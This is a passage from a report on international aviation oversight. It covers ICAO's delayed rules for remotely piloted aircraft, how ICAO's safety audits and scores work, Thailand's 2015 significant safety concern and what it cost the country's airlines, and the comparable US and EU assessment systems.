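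The same delay affects controllers, who need to know how soon an aircraft will respond to an instruction. The panel has assumed from the start that controllers could handle drones like any other traffic. Since March 2025, specialists in aircraft separation have been checking whether the present minimum distances are large enough to allow for the delay. Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, warns that drones may need larger distances, especially near airports. He calls this a potential "major defeat" for the panel and says that the controllers' federation has raised the possibility since 2018 and has sometimes been called a "problem maker" for it. He is a participant in the dispute, but the check was clearly necessary and started late.

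Even military interception needed new rules for drones. The existing rules rely heavily on visual signals between pilots, which do not work if one aircraft has no pilot on board. A drone's detect-and-avoid system might also steer it away from an approaching fighter. A task force set up in 2020 proposed a standard phrase for a drone that has lost its control link, and a warning to interceptors that the drone may still manoeuvre by itself.

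Performance-based rules are more limited for drones than for ocean tracking. Two airlines can report their positions through different satellites without causing each other problems, but a drone has to work with controllers, other aircraft and link providers in every country it crosses, so some of the required values must be the same everywhere. The Commission worried that the panel had put the values for control links into guidance material instead of standards. States have no duty to notify a difference from guidance, so a neighbouring state might not find out that a drone's link met a weaker requirement. ICAO's secretariat has since accepted that ICAO should publish initial values for particular situations, above all for flights over the high seas.

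### From 2026 to 2030

When the Council adopted Part IV in March 2024, ICAO announced that the "basic building blocks" for international drone operations were in place. Part IV took effect on 22 July 2024 and was to apply from 26 November 2026. Before the end of 2024, the Commission doubted that the other three packages would be finished by November 2026 and agreed to consider November 2028 instead.

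The Commission received a fuller report on the packages on 8 October 2025. After a long debate, it chose November 2030, a date by which it was highly confident that the other packages would also apply. IFATCA reports that the Commission considered the 2026 date unsafe without the full set of rules. Under Part IV alone, a government would have known how to certify an operator but would have had no common rule on what controllers should expect from the operator's aircraft or how those aircraft should avoid others.

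The panel approved all its remaining packages in March 2026, so the delay now allows for the usual review and for governments and companies to prepare. Some guidance for states is also unfinished. The new date for Part IV no longer matches the dates for rules that were ready earlier. An amendment extending safety management duties to international drone operators was due to apply from November 2026, and the proposed date for accommodating drones at airports was November 2028.

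The Council has probably confirmed the postponement, but the evidence is not conclusive. ICAO's *Order of Business for the Fourth Meeting* (2026) scheduled the amendment to Part IV for adoption by the Council on 27 March 2026, and the EU's draft position was to support it, but both documents predate the vote. Diotalevi, writing for a conference in late April, still described 2030 as a Commission proposal. The Council seldom rejects the Commission's amendments, and this one had little obvious opposition. If the Council did reject it, Part IV has applied since 26 November 2026.

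### Prudence or failure to keep pace

The Commission had a good case for waiting. If it had acted sooner, aviation authorities would have had to prepare national rules and certify operators while essential requirements were still changing, and might have had to redo much of that work. A collision between a drone and an airliner could also set back the whole industry. The controllers' observer agreed with the Commission's conclusions, which is unsurprising because controllers would have to manage the traffic.

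Critics can point out that nineteen years will have passed between the start of the work and the new date. Only days before the Commission debated a four-year delay, the 2025 Assembly called for faster rules on integrating drones, according to Mexico Business News' *ICAO Assembly Adopts Global Frameworks for Aviation Safety*. Waiting also carries safety risks. ICAO's rules for a collision avoidance system designed for drones will not apply before 2030 either, so controllers will have to handle any drones that do fly without that standardised protection.

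Some of the delay came from how the panel organised its work. Eight working groups and a collection of task forces wrote different parts, and the controllers' federation submitted three papers in which it asked for a review of how they fitted together. The panel's chair eventually acknowledged that the rules had consistency problems and that the project had management problems. The panel then checked each package against the other packages and the Annexes it relied on, and ran a "stress test" to see whether the rules were complete and understandable. Most of the faults it found were minor. But the secretariat had asked for a tabletop exercise to find gaps in the regulations, not a safety analysis, so the result is little evidence of how drones would behave in traffic.

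On balance, the Commission's 2025 decision about the date was prudent, but the Council should not have set that date in 2024. The Council adopted Part IV knowing that three related packages were unfinished, and doubts about the date arose within months. A more realistic approach would have been to tie Part IV to the completion of those packages, or to leave its date open until they were nearly ready. ICAO sometimes does this. For example, the date of a recent amendment on aeronautical information depends on proposals yet to come from another panel meeting.

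The Council now treats unrealistic dates as a general problem. ICAO's *Order of Business for the Third and Fourth Meetings* (2026) lists "SARPs Applicability Dates Challenges" as the first item for 25 March 2026. The EU, which has had its own trouble with late standards for AI, proposed looking for practical obstacles earlier and assessing a rule's effects more thoroughly before setting its applicability date. Such checks would probably have caught the problem with Part IV, because the missing packages were already known. They would have been less likely to catch the problem with distress tracking, where even the industry's own 2020 forecast was wrong.

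### What regulators did while they waited

Drones can still fly internationally despite ICAO's delay, because governments can approve flights one at a time. Since 1944 the Chicago Convention has required a pilotless aircraft to obtain special authorisation from each state it flies over. This works for a few flights, but an operator with a regular cargo network would have to satisfy every country on its routes separately. A government can go further within its own borders without waiting for ICAO. In August 2026, for example, the FAA, the manufacturer Elroy Air and the US state of Louisiana completed a demonstration with a remotely piloted hybrid-electric cargo aircraft, as AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) reported.

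National trials can give ICAO's panels evidence that they cannot get from a tabletop exercise, such as how often links fail and how quickly remote pilots respond. But the trials also encourage each country to build equipment and write rules around its own results, and a government that has done so will be reluctant to change them later. In October 2026, ICAO's Legal Committee confirmed that ICAO needs to keep working on how the Convention applies to aircraft without a pilot on board, partly to avoid fragmented national rules, according to ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026).

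ICAO's panel has spent part of the time on guidance for governments. Between its October 2025 and March 2026 meetings, a new group met 23 times in 14 weeks to explain plainly who is responsible for a control link: the state that certifies the aircraft, the state that approves the operator, or others involved in the flight. The group found other subjects on which states would need advice, and the panel will add a volume on implementing, certifying and supervising links to its manual. Many authorities will have to supervise a kind of service that is new to aviation, and a common applicability date will not guarantee that they have the staff to do it, even in 2030.

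## How ICAO audits a state and publishes the result

In March 1996, almost fifty years after the Chicago Convention came into force, ICAO began checking how well states supervise aviation. Governments agreed in stages to mandatory audits and to the publication of scores, and they still control some of what outsiders can learn.

### From voluntary checks to mandatory audits

The first checks were voluntary. According to ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011), only the assessed state received the report, and other states got a summary of the differences identified. Within two years ICAO had found numerous deficiencies, even among the volunteers. The directors general of civil aviation, who head the national authorities, met in Montréal in November 1997 to discuss a response. In 1998 the Assembly created the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme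 (USOAP). ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the increased frequency of accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s as the reason for the programme.

Audits became mandatory in January 1999, but ICAO still could not impose them. The Assembly urged each state to sign an agreement with ICAO under which audits would take place only with that state's consent. Under the 2011 manual, if a state refuses to sign, ICAO reports it to the Council and tells all the other member states. The penalty is publicity, as it is for a breach of the Convention. This has been enough to get auditors into nearly every country. By the start of 2025, ICAO had audited 187 states, which supervise 99 per cent of international air traffic. The six exceptions were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen, all very small or affected by conflict.

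At first the audits covered only crew licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. In 2001 the Assembly wanted to add air traffic services, airports and accident investigation. The Council delayed that expansion and then proposed a bigger one, which the Assembly approved in 2004. From 2005, audits covered all the safety-related Annexes, and ICAO was to visit every state at least once every six years.

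Under the six-year cycle, ICAO gave a large, well-run authority the same attention as a failing one. Henry Gourdji, then head of ICAO's audit section, said "our hands were tied" between audits because ICAO could not return to a country for six years, even if it had the staff (Donoghue, 2010, *A New Approach*). A study group compared six alternatives and chose continuous monitoring, in which ICAO collects information about all states all the time and sends auditors where the risk seems greatest.

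At a safety conference in March 2010, some governments feared that a two-year transition to continuous monitoring would overwhelm small authorities, and some suggested taking as long as six years. The conference supported the new approach but asked for regular progress reports so that the Council could extend the transition if necessary. No extension was needed, and continuous monitoring started in January 2013.

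### How the results became public

The 1998 Assembly had called for more disclosure, but the decisive agreement came at another conference of directors general in March 2006. The directors disagreed about how much to publish and reached a compromise. Every state would release its result, but could choose between a full report and a one-page chart.

AeroSafety World (2008), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, describes these differences without naming the governments that resisted fuller publication, and the governments did not explain their choices on ICAO's website. The directors general supported publication because they wanted governments to comply with ICAO's requirements sooner, and they agreed to raise public awareness of deficiencies and of what it would cost to correct them. Accidents also increased demand for publication. After an airliner ran off a runway in June 2003,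 the Netherlands asked ICAO to examine how the public could see audit results, because European governments' different treatment of airlines with safety problems was confusing passengers. For reluctant governments, the option of publishing only the chart probably mattered most, because it let them agree to publication without releasing any findings.

The chart rated a state from 1 to 10 on each of eight parts of its oversight system. The full reports averaged 152 pages. By mid-2008 every member state had agreed to publish something, and results for 28 of the 190 were online, half of them as charts alone. Another 47 states had chosen the chart for results still to come. Australia, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands were among them, although all four had released a full summary report after their previous audit. They chose to publish less than before, even though the Netherlands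 had asked for public results.

Meanwhile Indonesia, Jordan, Sudan, and Trinidad and Tobago, which had released nothing from their first audits, published full reports. Indonesia published all 272 pages of its report even though its result was worse than the world average. Poor countries were therefore not the only ones reluctant to publish details.

Full reports revealed weaknesses to outsiders that a row of squares on a chart could not have shown. Of the first fourteen states to publish full reports, seven, including Canada, Italy and New Zealand, had a policy of notifying ICAO of differences but no procedure or systematic review to identify them. This was an important weakness because Article 38 of the Convention depends on such notices.

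States gave up their choice of format when they signed the agreement for continuous monitoring. Under the agreement, ICAO publishes a standardised result for every state and makes all the safety information from its audits available to the other member states. However, the public result resembles the chart more than the report.

### What the auditors look for

ICAO divides a state's safety oversight system into eight critical elements. ICAO's *Overview of the USOAP CMA*, a training presentation, lists the kinds of evidence a state can show for each.

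| Critical element | What the state needs | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | A law that lets the authority enforce rules and gives its inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | The law, treaties |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | Detailed national rules that conform to the Annexes | Regulations, the procedure for amending them |
| 3. State system and functions | An authority with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | Budget decisions, organisation charts |
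| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Minimum qualifications and regular training for technical staff | Training plans and records |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Manuals, equipment and current information for inspectors, and guidance for companies | Handbooks, checklists |
| 6. Licensing, certification, authorisation and approval | Checks before a person or company may start an activity | Completed checklists, certificates |
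| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections of those who already hold a licence or certificate | Inspection programmes and reports |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of problems, by enforcement if necessary | Letters to companies, fines, suspended licences |

ICAO calls the first five "establishment" elements and the last three "implementation" elements. A government can establish much quickly by borrowing another country's regulations, but must then keep them current. ICAO found that 35 per cent of the states that had adopted or adapted other countries' rules had no full process for updating them when an Annex changed. The implementation elements depend on what inspectors do every week and on whether the authority is willing to suspend an airline's certificate.

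Auditors also sort their work into eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the authority, personnel licensing and training, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident and incident investigation, air navigation services, and airports. Each checklist item, called a protocol question, belongs to one critical element and one area. For example, a question about whether inspectors visit airlines as often as planned would fall under the surveillance element and the aircraft operations area. The questions come from the Convention, the Annexes, ICAO's more detailed procedures and its guidance material, so a state can fail one without breaching a standard.

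The 2020 edition of the checklist had 790 questions. ICAO published the next edition at the end of 2024, for audits starting after 1 July 2025. The new edition updates questions to match amended Annexes and adds a ninth area on state safety programmes, which are governments' systems for finding and reducing risks across their whole aviation sectors. Questions about safety management systems, the equivalent within an airline or airport, are spread across the existing areas.

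Previously, ICAO assessed state safety programmes separately. It rated how mature each part was, with no effect on the state's score, and had done this in only six countries by 2025. Under the new edition, auditors mark these questions satisfactory or not satisfactory like any others, but the mark is supposed to reflect how the programme performs, not just whether it exists. This is harder to judge, and ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) acknowledges the difficulty of auditing performance-based rules. ICAO planned to test and adjust the new method in 2025 and use it fully in 2026.

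### One audit from selection to validation

ICAO chooses which states to visit based on their risk profiles and on regional balance. A state's profile includes its last score, the time since its last audit, the volume and growth of its air traffic, its accident rate, its progress in correcting earlier findings and any request to postpone an audit. ICAO has been looking at further sources, such as the results of American and European inspections of foreign aircraft on the ground. It publishes a provisional plan each June and an updated one in January.

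Under the 2011 manual, ICAO gives a state at least 120 days' notice of an audit and tells it the auditors' names at least 45 days before they arrive. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2023) has since replaced that manual, so some of these intervals may have changed.

ICAO expects the state to assess itself before the visit and to keep that assessment current between audits. ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024) explains that for each protocol question, officials enter a status, justify it in remarks and attach evidence. A careful authority can find its own weaknesses this way. ICAO uses the answers to prepare the audit but does not count them towards the score, which removes one reason to exaggerate.

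The visiting team consists of a leader and specialists in the areas under review, many of them on loan from governments. Indonesia's audit in 2007 lasted ten days. The team interviews officials and examines documents. It follows a "show me" principle, marking a question not satisfactory if there isn't sufficient evidence. If an authority claims to have inspected an airline six times in the past year but can produce only two reports, the auditors can credit only two inspections, even if all six took place. The rule makes audits in different countries easier to compare, though it favours authorities that keep good files.

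Each unsatisfactory answer produces a finding. The team discusses problems with officials every day, so nothing in the closing meeting should surprise them. It also leaves them draft findings so they can start on corrections. ICAO then has 90 days to send a draft report to the audited state only. The state has 45 days to comment, and ICAO publishes the final report to member states within another 30 days. The process can therefore take 165 days from the end of the visit, or longer if the report needs translation.

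The state also has 45 days to submit a corrective action plan. For every finding, the plan must describe the remedy, name the office responsible and give a completion date. ICAO asks for a better plan if the remedy does not deal with the whole finding. It cannot dictate the remedy, because its audit principles leave decisions about corrective action to the sovereign state.

When the state reports that it has carried out the plan, ICAO checks the corrections. For most establishment questions, staff in Montréal can review a new law or manual without travelling. Implementation questions require a visit or a remote review by video. ICAO considers a follow-up visit, called a validation mission, once the state has completed about 75 per cent of its plans in the area concerned and uploaded all the evidence. The state must correct every deficiency in a finding to close it, and ICAO gives no credit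 for partial correction.

Monitoring is continuous, but the score changes only after an audit or a validation. From 2022 to 2024, ICAO carried out 36 audits, another six limited to particular subjects, and 15 validation missions. At twelve audits a year, ICAO would need about sixteen years to audit all 193 states once, compared with six years under the old cycle. The 2022 to 2024 period included the recovery from the pandemic, and risk-based selection is meant to let some states go longer between audits. Even so, a published score may describe an authority as it was many years ago.

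### How ICAO calculates the score

The effective implementation score is the share of applicable questions that a state satisfies:

**Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100**

A question does not apply to a state that has no activity in the area it covers. Many countries, for instance, do not design or manufacture aircraft. Suppose 700 of the 790 questions apply to a state. If it satisfies 490, its score is 490 ÷ 700 × 100, or 70 per cent. If it then closes 149 findings, it satisfies 639 questions and its score rises to 91.3 per cent.

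Every question counts equally. In this example, each finding that the state closes adds one seventh of a percentage point, whether the fault was a missing training record or a failure to inspect airlines. At the time of the 2011 manual, ICAO instead calculated a percentage for each critical element and averaged the eight, so a question in an element with 20 questions affected the result ten times as much as one in an element with 200. The present formula is simpler, but it gives an element more weight just because ICAO has written more questions about it.

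Equal weighting can also hide large differences between authorities. Suppose that 450 of the 700 questions concern establishment and 250 concern implementation, and compare two invented states:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment questions satisfied | 390 of 450 | 290 of 450 |
| Implementation questions satisfied | 100 of 250 | 200 of 250 |
| Overall score | 70% | 70% |
| Implementation score | 40% | 80% |

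State A has good laws and manuals but seldom applies them. State B has untidy rules, but its inspectors do most of their work. State A could raise its overall score to 78.6 per cent by closing its 60 remaining establishment findings, without carrying out any more inspections. ICAO could confirm most of that progress without a visit.

ICAO added two further scores on the recommendation of an expert group. One covers only the implementation questions, which fall under critical elements 6 to 8. The other covers priority questions, which ICAO considers to have a significant effect on the safety of operations. Both use the same formula. A low score on the priority questions calls for urgent correction because it can point to a higher risk of a significant safety concern. The implementation score addresses an imbalance in states' results, which at the end of 2024 averaged 78.3 per cent on basic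 legislation but only 57.1 per cent on resolving safety issues.

ICAO also recalculates a state's overall score whenever it amends the checklist questions, so the score may rise or fall even if nothing in the state's aviation authority has changed.

### How a significant safety concern begins and ends

ICAO raises a significant safety concern when a state lets the holder of a licence, certificate or other approval use it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, an authority might let an airline fly abroad although nobody has established that its pilots have the required training. The test is immediate risk, so a state's percentage score doesn't determine whether it receives this warning.

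Concerns usually arise during an audit or validation mission, but ICAO can also act on other information. It can send a state a mandatory information request, and an incomplete or late answer may lead to a finding or, if the matter is serious enough, a significant safety concern.

Under the 2011 manual, if an auditor suspects a concern during a visit, the team leader verifies it and tells the state at once, so that it can start to correct the problem. The concern is still preliminary at this point, and a committee at ICAO's headquarters then reviews the evidence. Its members are the deputy director responsible for safety monitoring, the head of the audit section, a specialist in the subject and, if available, the team leader. The committee can confirm the concern, return it to its author with technical changes, or reject it because the evidence is weak or the wording vague. If the problem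 is real but not serious enough to count as a concern, it becomes an ordinary finding. All the members named in the manual come from ICAO's staff or the audit itself, so governments do not vote on whether to issue a warning about another state.

ICAO notifies the state of the concern in writing within 15 days of the end of the visit and sets a deadline for action. If the state corrects the problem in time, ICAO does not post the concern. Otherwise, it informs all member states through its restricted website. The deadline gives a government a strong reason to act quickly, since a published warning can lead other governments to restrict that state's airlines. It also means the public may never hear of a serious problem that a state corrected within a few weeks.

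ICAO lifts a published concern only after the state shows that it has corrected the problem. A promise or an approved plan is not enough. A validation team may examine the evidence on site, but headquarters decides whether the concern is resolved.

ICAO identified eleven significant safety concerns from 2022 to 2024 and resolved five, according to ICAO (2025). Nine remained open on 31 December 2024, in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Eight of the nine dated from those three years and one from 2018, so only three of the eleven new concerns had been resolved. The other two resolved concerns were older. Some of the eight may have been only months old, but the case from 2018 shows that a published warning can remain unresolved for more than six years.

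### What the public can see and what only states can see

Anyone can look up a state's scores on the *Safety Audit Results* page of ICAO's public website and compare them by category with other countries or the world average. Most of the detail is in a restricted online system. The draft procedures that ICAO presented to the 2025 Assembly set out who may see which parts of that system.

| Who can see it | Information |
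|---|---|
| The public | Effective implementation scores, overall and by category; notices of unresolved significant safety concerns; the schedule of audits, including which states have deferred one |
| All member states | Final audit reports; individual findings and the evidence that auditors reviewed; priority and implementation scores; details of unresolved significant safety concerns and the plans to correct them |
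| Only ICAO and the state concerned, unless that state agrees to release it | Self-assessments and their supporting evidence; other corrective action plans; the state's questionnaire on its aviation activities |

Other governments can see a state's progress on its corrective action plans, but not the plans themselves. Regional safety organisations that have an agreement with ICAO can see the final reports and findings too. All of them are supposed to use the information only to improve safety. A state may also publish its own final report, as some did after 2006. ICAO is more secretive about its separate audits of aviation security.

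A foreign regulator can find out exactly why a state scored 60 per cent before deciding whether to admit that state's airlines. A passenger or journalist can see the 60 per cent, but not the questions behind it or the priority score that ICAO treats as a sign of urgent trouble.

Like the score, the public notice of a significant safety concern is about the authority, not its airlines. In the resolution it drafted for the 2025 Assembly, ICAO's Council described the purpose of sharing these concerns with the public as allowing "an informed decision about the safety of air transportation". For information about airlines, ICAO refers passengers to the travel advice of national or regional authorities, some of which can read the full findings.

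## Thailand: what a published safety concern costs

In 2015 ICAO warned that Thailand was not supervising its airlines properly. Thailand needed more than two years and a new aviation authority to get the warning lifted, and in the meantime two of its newer airlines could not expand in Japan or South Korea. Foreign governments, not ICAO, imposed these limits after ICAO told them what its auditors had found, and their responses varied.

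### The audit and the first restrictions

ICAO's auditors visited Thailand from 19 to 30 January 2015. An ICAO spokesperson told reporters that their concerns were mainly about "air operator certification procedures", according to the aviation blog Air101 (2015). Before an airline may fly, its national authority must certify that it can operate safely. Thai airlines had their certificates, but ICAO doubted the checks done before they were issued. CAAT, the authority that now regulates Thai aviation, counts 572 findings from the audit, 33 of them significant safety concerns. Thailand's effective implementation score was 34.2 per cent.

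ICAO told other governments about its concern before it told the public. *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety* (The Jakarta Post, 2015) cites a South Korean official who dated the notice to 20 March. Within a week, Japan had blocked new flights from Thailand, but not existing ones. South Korea and China soon stopped Thai airlines from adding charters and routes. States have to accept each other's certificates only if those certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards, and ICAO had just given all three governments reason to doubt that Thailand's did.

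Thailand's prime minister, Prayuth Chan-ocha, told his foreign minister to discuss the ban with Japan and ordered an overhaul of the aviation department. His government offered to fix the problems within two years, but ICAO reportedly wanted them fixed in nine months. Thailand had 90 days from the March warning to make improvements, according to JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015), but did not make enough. On 18 June ICAO put a red flag next to Thailand's name on its public website.

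### What the airlines lost

Foreign governments restricted charter flights first, because they approve them case by case. The Star's *Flight bans could affect AirAsiaX* (2015) reports estimates from the first weeks. The head of Thailand's aviation department expected the restrictions to affect nearly 120,000 passengers to Japan within two months, 77,000 of them on Thai AirAsia X, a low-cost airline. Its competitor NokScoot estimated that it lost about 400 million baht ($12 million) in revenue after Japan refused 44 charter flights. Thai AirAsia X thought it might lose 500 million baht that year, about 8 per cent of its forecast revenue.

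The final losses may have been smaller. Japan and South Korea relaxed their charter bans in April and May for the Thai holiday season, according to *ICAO SSC status could more than clip Thai carriers' wings* (Jaengprajak, 2015), an analysis for a Thai bank. NokScoot also planned to move about 20,000 of its passengers to Thai Airways, so some of the money would stay in the country.

The limits on growth lasted longer. In Japan, Thai AirAsia X could not open routes, add flights to existing ones or change aircraft types, as Bangkok Post's *TAAX, NokScoot put expansion on ice* reported at the end of 2015. NokScoot was worse off because it had not yet started scheduled flights to Japan or South Korea, so it had no routes there to keep. It lost 298 million baht in the third quarter. The safety concern was only part of the cause, since earlier regulatory delays had already held back its launch,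 according to CAPA's *NokScoot and Thai AirAsia X set back by new ICAO-driven restrictions*.

Thai AirAsia X's route to Sapporo in northern Japan shows what the sanction applied to. The airline kept the route going for three months with aircraft, crews and flight codes from its Malaysian parent, AirAsia X. Japan presumably accepted these flights because Malaysia's authority supervised them. The Thai airline could not persuade Japan to let it continue with its own aircraft, and it ended the service in August.

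China was more lenient. Despite its restrictions in the spring, it let Thai AirAsia X start flights to Shanghai in October and NokScoot start flights to Qingdao in November. Both airlines used the Chinese market to keep their aircraft busy.

Thai Airways, the national airline, was affected much less. It carried 18.4 million passengers in 2015, up from 17.7 million the year before, according to Thai Airways (2016). CAPA's *Thai Airways remains in the red but operating loss narrows significantly* (2016) reported that the airline's revenue fell by only 1.2 per cent. EIC (2015), the same bank's research unit, called the effect on Thai aviation "mild and limited". A freeze on new flights does little immediate harm to an airline with established routes that is closing the unprofitable ones.

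The US aviation regulator, the FAA, reassessed Thailand in July 2015 and on 1 December downgraded it to Category 2, the lower of its two safety ratings. Thai airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not start new ones. The downgrade had little immediate effect on Thai Airways because it had dropped its last US route, to Los Angeles via Seoul, in late October, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2*. A European ban would have been far more serious, since European destinations brought in a third of the airline's revenue, according to its president, quoted in Payload Asia. On 10 December the European Commission (2015) announced that it would not ban any Thai airline for now, but kept the option open.

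### A new regulator and new certificates

Thailand's old aviation department had regulated the industry, run airports and investigated accidents, so in some cases it had to supervise itself. On 1 October 2015 the government divided these jobs among three bodies and gave regulation to the new Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). CAAT then had to recertify every Thai airline that wanted to fly abroad.

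| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2016 | CAAT starts recertifying airlines |
| 27 February 2017 | Bangkok Airways receives the first new certificate |
| 1 September 2017 | Airlines without a new certificate must stop flying abroad |
| 20–27 September 2017 | ICAO's validation mission checks the corrections |
| 6 October 2017 | ICAO removes the red flag |
| 22 April 2025 | The United States returns Thailand to Category 1 |

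The dates for the recertification and the red flag come from CAAT's *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017), and those for the US rating come from CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). The British regulator's consultancy sent experts to help Thailand starting in April 2016, and France, Japan and the EU also assisted.

Thailand itself imposed the harshest restriction. Japan, South Korea and the United States had let existing scheduled flights continue, but CAAT stopped international flights by any airline that had not passed the new checks by September 2017. Nine airlines had passed by then. CAAT had checked the largest operations early, and the first five airlines to pass flew about 77 per cent of Thai airlines' international routes.

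ICAO removed the flag because Thailand had corrected the immediate risk, mainly in how it certified airlines. At that point, 463 of the 572 findings were still open, and only 41.5 per cent of Thailand's answers on the checklist were satisfactory. A second mission about a year and a half later raised that score to 65.1 per cent, according to CAAT's preliminary figures.

In 2017 Thailand hoped to regain the top US rating by 2018, but it didn't do so until 2025. The FAA began a new assessment in November 2024 and made 36 findings, which Thailand resolved by March 2025. The process probably took so long partly because no Thai airline had US flights at stake.

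The upgrade had less to do with United Airlines' return to Bangkok in October 2025 than CAAT claimed. Category 2 had restricted Thai airlines but had not barred American ones from flying to Thailand. United had also left more than eleven years earlier, before ICAO's audit.

### How a warning leads to costs

Insurers, aircraft lessors and partner airlines make their own decisions about the added risk once ICAO has issued a warning and governments have restricted flights.

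The Philippines went through this for longer than Thailand. The FAA downgraded it in 2008, ICAO found a significant safety concern in 2009 and the EU banned its airlines in 2010. Jaengprajak reports that Philippine Airlines then had to pay more for aircraft leases and insurance, and accept stricter maintenance terms from lessors. Its revenue grew by an average of only 0.3 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. Low-cost competitors were also taking its passengers, so the downgrades do not explain all of the stagnation.

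An airline can also lose passengers because of a downgrade even if it never flies to the United States. In a code-share, an airline sells seats under its own flight number on a flight that another airline operates, and US airlines cannot do this on flights by airlines from a Category 2 country.

These costs give airlines a reason to press their government for better oversight, and sometimes to pay for it. Philippine Airlines hired an American consultant to train the national authority, and ICAO lifted its warning a year later. Four Thai airlines planned to raise 17 million baht for similar help. Airline funding can speed up improvements in oversight, but it leaves a regulator indebted to companies it must be willing to ground.

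### The American and European systems

The United States began assessing foreign aviation authorities more than three years before ICAO's first voluntary checks. The FAA made trial visits to 12 countries and formally began its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme in August 1992. In 1994 it decided to publish the results. Two-thirds of the authorities it initially assessed did not fully meet their oversight duties under the Chicago Convention, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024).

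The programme rates countries, not airlines. Category 1 means a country's authority meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means it does not. The rating covers only flights to and from the United States and code-shares with US airlines. The FAA normally sends its own team, which works from a checklist based on ICAO's eight critical elements. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), which is still in force, says the agency may use other reliable evidence, with or without a visit. An ICAO audit could therefore lead directly to a downgrade, although the FAA did its own assessment of Thailand.

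By 2022, 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA (2022) cited as broad evidence that the programme works. The comparison with 1994 is too favourable, because in 2013 the FAA decided to drop countries that had gone four years without flights to the United States or code-shares with US airlines and had little contact with the agency. Some countries may have left the list by giving up on the US market, without improving their oversight.

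The EU Air Safety List, which dates from 2006, bans or restricts individual airlines, but mostly for their governments' failures. After the June 2026 update, it banned 154 airlines, including 126 from 16 countries whose authorities supervised them inadequately (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). A ban is much stricter than Category 2 because it stops existing flights. Banned airlines may not even fly over the EU, and the list can include airlines that do not serve Europe, as a warning to travellers (Delpero, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?*, 2026). The warning seems to work on those who see it, since only 8 per cent of Europeans say they would still book with a listed airline. However, only half know that the list exists.

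The EU uses ICAO's findings partly to decide which aircraft to inspect. Its aviation safety agency, EASA, analyses the audit reports, and the European Commission has asked member states to prioritise inspecting aircraft from countries with a significant safety concern. Inspectors examine these aircraft on the ground at European airports, and the results can help show whether a ban is justified. The EU can therefore reach a different conclusion from ICAO. In 2015 it banned most of Indonesia's airlines even though the country had no red flag from ICAO, and it imposed no ban on Thailand, which did have one.

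### The US reviews of 2026

FAA auditors have reported 21 gaps in Mexico's oversight. Mexico keeps Category 1 for now, and the final ruling is due in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026). The auditors plan to return from 16 to 18 December 2026. Mexico's transport ministry admits that three US audits over fifteen years have found the same faults: too little money, too few inspectors, and outdated training and laws, as El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026) reports. Yet Mexico was in Category 1 on the FAA's list of April 2025. The threat of losing access may lead a government to prepare for an audit but still underfund its authority between audits.

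Kazakhstan must pass the assessment before its airlines can enter the US market. The FAA finished a five-day audit there in the autumn. *FAA Completes Safety Audit Of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) describes the audit as a step towards Category 1 and US flights by the airline Air Astana. Mexican airlines already serve the US market but risk losing the right to expand there.

India's five-day review ran from 16 to 20 November. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that the FAA has briefed Indian officials, but the FAA has not announced a new rating. India spent 2014 and part of 2015 in Category 2. Air India is the only Indian airline with direct flights to the United States, so a downgrade would mainly affect that airline.

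### Who decides whose faults matter

These systems give rich countries with large markets a power that most governments lack. Japan can freeze a Thai airline's expansion, but a small country that distrusts American oversight has little to withhold from American airlines. Such power can also serve other interests. The US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, only recently reopened routes from Mexico City to Mexican airlines after a long dispute, according to CAPA's *Mexican carriers continue to face uncertainty on transborder routes*. Mexico therefore has to deal with the same department on both routes and safety audits, though this is not evidence that the US uses the audits as a bargaining tool. Outsiders cannot easily check the audits' findings, because Mexico's aviation authority has classified them for five years on national security grounds.

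Using ICAO's standards and findings limits this power somewhat, since a government that restricts flights can point to rules the other state has also accepted. But it does not make the treatment equal, since China and Japan had the same information from ICAO about Thailand and only Japan kept its market closed to new Thai routes.

A poor score does a government little harm if no one restricts its airlines, which is also why some writers propose trade limits for AI. Djibouti, Eritrea, Haiti, Kyrgyzstan and Malawi still had red flags when ICAO removed Thailand's, and each had much less traffic for foreign governments to restrict than Thailand did. But losing access to foreign markets does not guarantee quick reform. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006 and lifted the ban only in June 2026, after Kyrgyzstan had suspended the certificates of five of them, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts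 ban on Kyrgyz carriers* (2026).

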